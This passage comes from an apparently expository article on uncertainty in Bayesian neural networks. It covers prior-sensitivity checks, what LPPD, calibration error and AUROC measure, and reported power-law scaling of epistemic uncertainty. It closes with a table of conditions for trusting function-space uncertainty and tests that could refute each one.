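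The opposite failure is also possible. Suppose the true function is y = x up to x = 2 and stays at 2 beyond that, and all 100 training inputs lie below 2. The exact posterior of the two-weight model has good coverage in that range. At x = 10, it predicts a function value of about 9.9 with a standard deviation of 1, but the true value is 2. The model contains only straight lines, so its uncertainty cannot account for a bend.

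One check that takes little compute is to change the prior and recompute the forecasts at the expected inputs. Doubling the prior standard deviation of c raises the forecast's standard deviation from 3.2 to 6.1 at x₂ = 3 but does not change it at x₂ = 0. Where the standard deviation changes this much, the prior determines the interval. The check would miss the bend, because every prior over straight lines rules it out.

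### What the scores measure

LPPD, the average log density that forecasts assign to held-out outcomes, is a proper score, meaning that no forecast scores better on average than the true distribution of the outcomes. It therefore measures overall forecast quality well, but it barely responds to epistemic uncertainty when data are plentiful.

In the two-weight model with 100 observations and inputs of ±1, a forecaster that uses the correct variance of 1.01 scores only 0.000025 nats per outcome better on average than one that ignores the uncertainty about the slope and uses 1. This difference varies so much between outcomes that detecting it reliably would take more than 300,000 held-out outcomes. Two methods with nearly equal LPPD can therefore give very different estimates of how uncertain the function is.

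A method can also score well with the wrong posterior. Cold posteriors gave more accurate image classifiers than the ordinary posterior when training used augmented data, and mean-field inference predicts better than the exact two-weight posterior if the true slope is 0. This is consistent with Bayes' rule because the exact posterior predictive distribution has the best expected LPPD averaged over functions drawn from the prior, while a test set comes from a single function. An error in the sampling can by chance move the forecast towards that function.

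**Calibration error** compares stated confidence with actual accuracy. For a classifier, it is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of predictions with similar confidence. A classifier that always assigns 10% to each of ten equally common classes has zero calibration error, but its predictions give no information about which class is correct. The average can also hide opposite errors. If a classifier states 80% confidence for two equally large groups of patients and is right for 95% of one and 65% of the other, its calibration error is zero.

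Papers usually measure **detection of unfamiliar inputs** by AUROC, which depends only on how a method ranks inputs by uncertainty, so multiplying every uncertainty by 100 leaves it unchanged. In the example with x₂, suppose the familiar inputs have x₁ = ±1 and x₂ = 0, and the unfamiliar ones have x₂ = 3. Ranking by the variance of the function gives a perfect AUROC of 1 whether the prior standard deviation of c is 1 or 0.01, even though c adds a standard deviation of 3 to the forecast at the unfamiliar inputs in the first case and 0.03 in the second.

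Researchers often split a classifier's uncertainty using entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. The total is the entropy of the average forecast, the aleatoric part (the noise in the data) is the average entropy of the individual forecasts, and the epistemic part is the difference. If one sampled network gives a class 90% and another gives it 10%, the total is 0.69 nats and the epistemic part is 0.37. If both give 50%, the total is again 0.69 but the epistemic part is zero. Rosso and colleagues list objections to this split, including that the two parts tend to rise and fall together in practice and that the epistemic part can collapse in large ensembles, which makes the forecasts overconfident.

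### How predictive uncertainty shrinks with data

In a regular model, the epistemic variance of a forecast falls like 1/n. To see what happens in neural networks, Rosso and colleagues trained image classifiers on growing subsets of the data and measured the three entropy-based quantities on a fixed test set. Their methods included deep ensembles, Gaussian approximations, MCMC over the first one or two layers, and Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units at prediction time and treats the varying outputs as samples.

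The uncertainties mostly followed power laws, n^γ, but the exponent γ varied unpredictably with the architecture, the optimiser and the method. Classifiers tested on corrupted images and a small language model that learned addition modulo 97 showed the same pattern. However, epistemic uncertainty rose with more data when dropout was combined with an optimiser that seeks flat regions of the loss. It stayed constant when the pre-trained language model Phi-2 was fine-tuned, probably because there was much less fine-tuning data than pre-training data.

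The effect of model size on epistemic uncertainty varied. Uncertainty increased with size for a variational method, changed little for dropout in convolutional networks, and fell slowly in vision transformers. Rosso and colleagues suggest that extra units mostly add relabelled copies of the same functions, which would explain why size had little effect in the convolutional networks.

Many of the lines were fitted to four subsets, ranging from 25% to 100% of the training images, and most smooth curves look straight on logarithmic axes over a fourfold range. The best test of extrapolation used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a network with two hidden layers of 32 units, trained on a two-dimensional toy problem with data sets of 100 to a million examples. The power law fitted to the smaller data sets predicted the epistemic uncertainty at the larger ones well.

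Rosso and colleagues conclude that even large data sets typically leave epistemic uncertainty too big to ignore. Their experiments support this for the approximations people use, but don't show whether the exact posterior would be equally uncertain, because a dropout rate of 50% adds noise however much data the network has seen.

They also suggest a link to singular learning theory, which they call speculative. For linear regression with d weights, they derive a formula in which the epistemic part of the entropy averages d/(2n). This matches the leading term λ/n of Watanabe's prediction error, because the learning coefficient λ is d/2 in a regular model. The two-weight model fits the same pattern at slope 1, where the epistemic part is about 1/(2n) and λ is ½.

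The link is harder to extend to the experiments. For a fixed network, the exponent is always −1 and λ sets only the height of the curve, so λ alone cannot explain exponents that vary. Theory for functions of limited smoothness offers a more natural explanation, since the squared error then falls more slowly than 1/n. For one input and smoothness β = 1, the rate is n^(−2/3). Watanabe's theory also describes the spread of the posterior with a separate quantity, the singular fluctuation, which equals λ in regular models but can differ from it in singular ones. Epistemic uncertainty measures spread, so it may follow the singular fluctuation instead.

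### When function-space uncertainty is enough

Reporting only the uncertainty about the function is justified if the conditions below hold. Each condition has a test that could show it to be false. The third and fourth tests need simulated data. A few hundred simulated data sets are enough to estimate 95% coverage to within about 2 percentage points.

| Condition | Test that would refute it |
|---|---|
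| The application uses only the network's outputs. | Swap or rescale hidden units so that the function stays the same, then repeat the final calculation. A different result refutes the condition. |
| The method gives one function one uncertainty. | Rewrite the trained network in an equivalent form, with rescaled weights or an extra layer, and run the method again. Different intervals refute the condition. |
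| The computation gives a good approximation to the function-space posterior. | Draw functions from the prior, simulate data from each, and run the whole method. Coverage clearly above or below the stated level refutes the condition. |
| The prior and architecture suit the true function. | Simulate data from functions that an expert finds plausible, including rough ones and ones with bends. Low coverage for any of them refutes the condition. |
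| The data, and not the prior, determine the forecasts at the inputs that matter. | Double the prior standard deviation of the weights and recompute the forecasts there. A large change refutes the condition. |
| The noise model is right. | Count how many held-out outcomes fall inside the forecast intervals, separately for each important group of inputs. Coverage that differs between groups refutes the condition. |
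| Uncertainty will keep shrinking at the measured rate. | Fit the power law to the smaller subsets and predict the uncertainty at the largest. A clear miss refutes the condition. |
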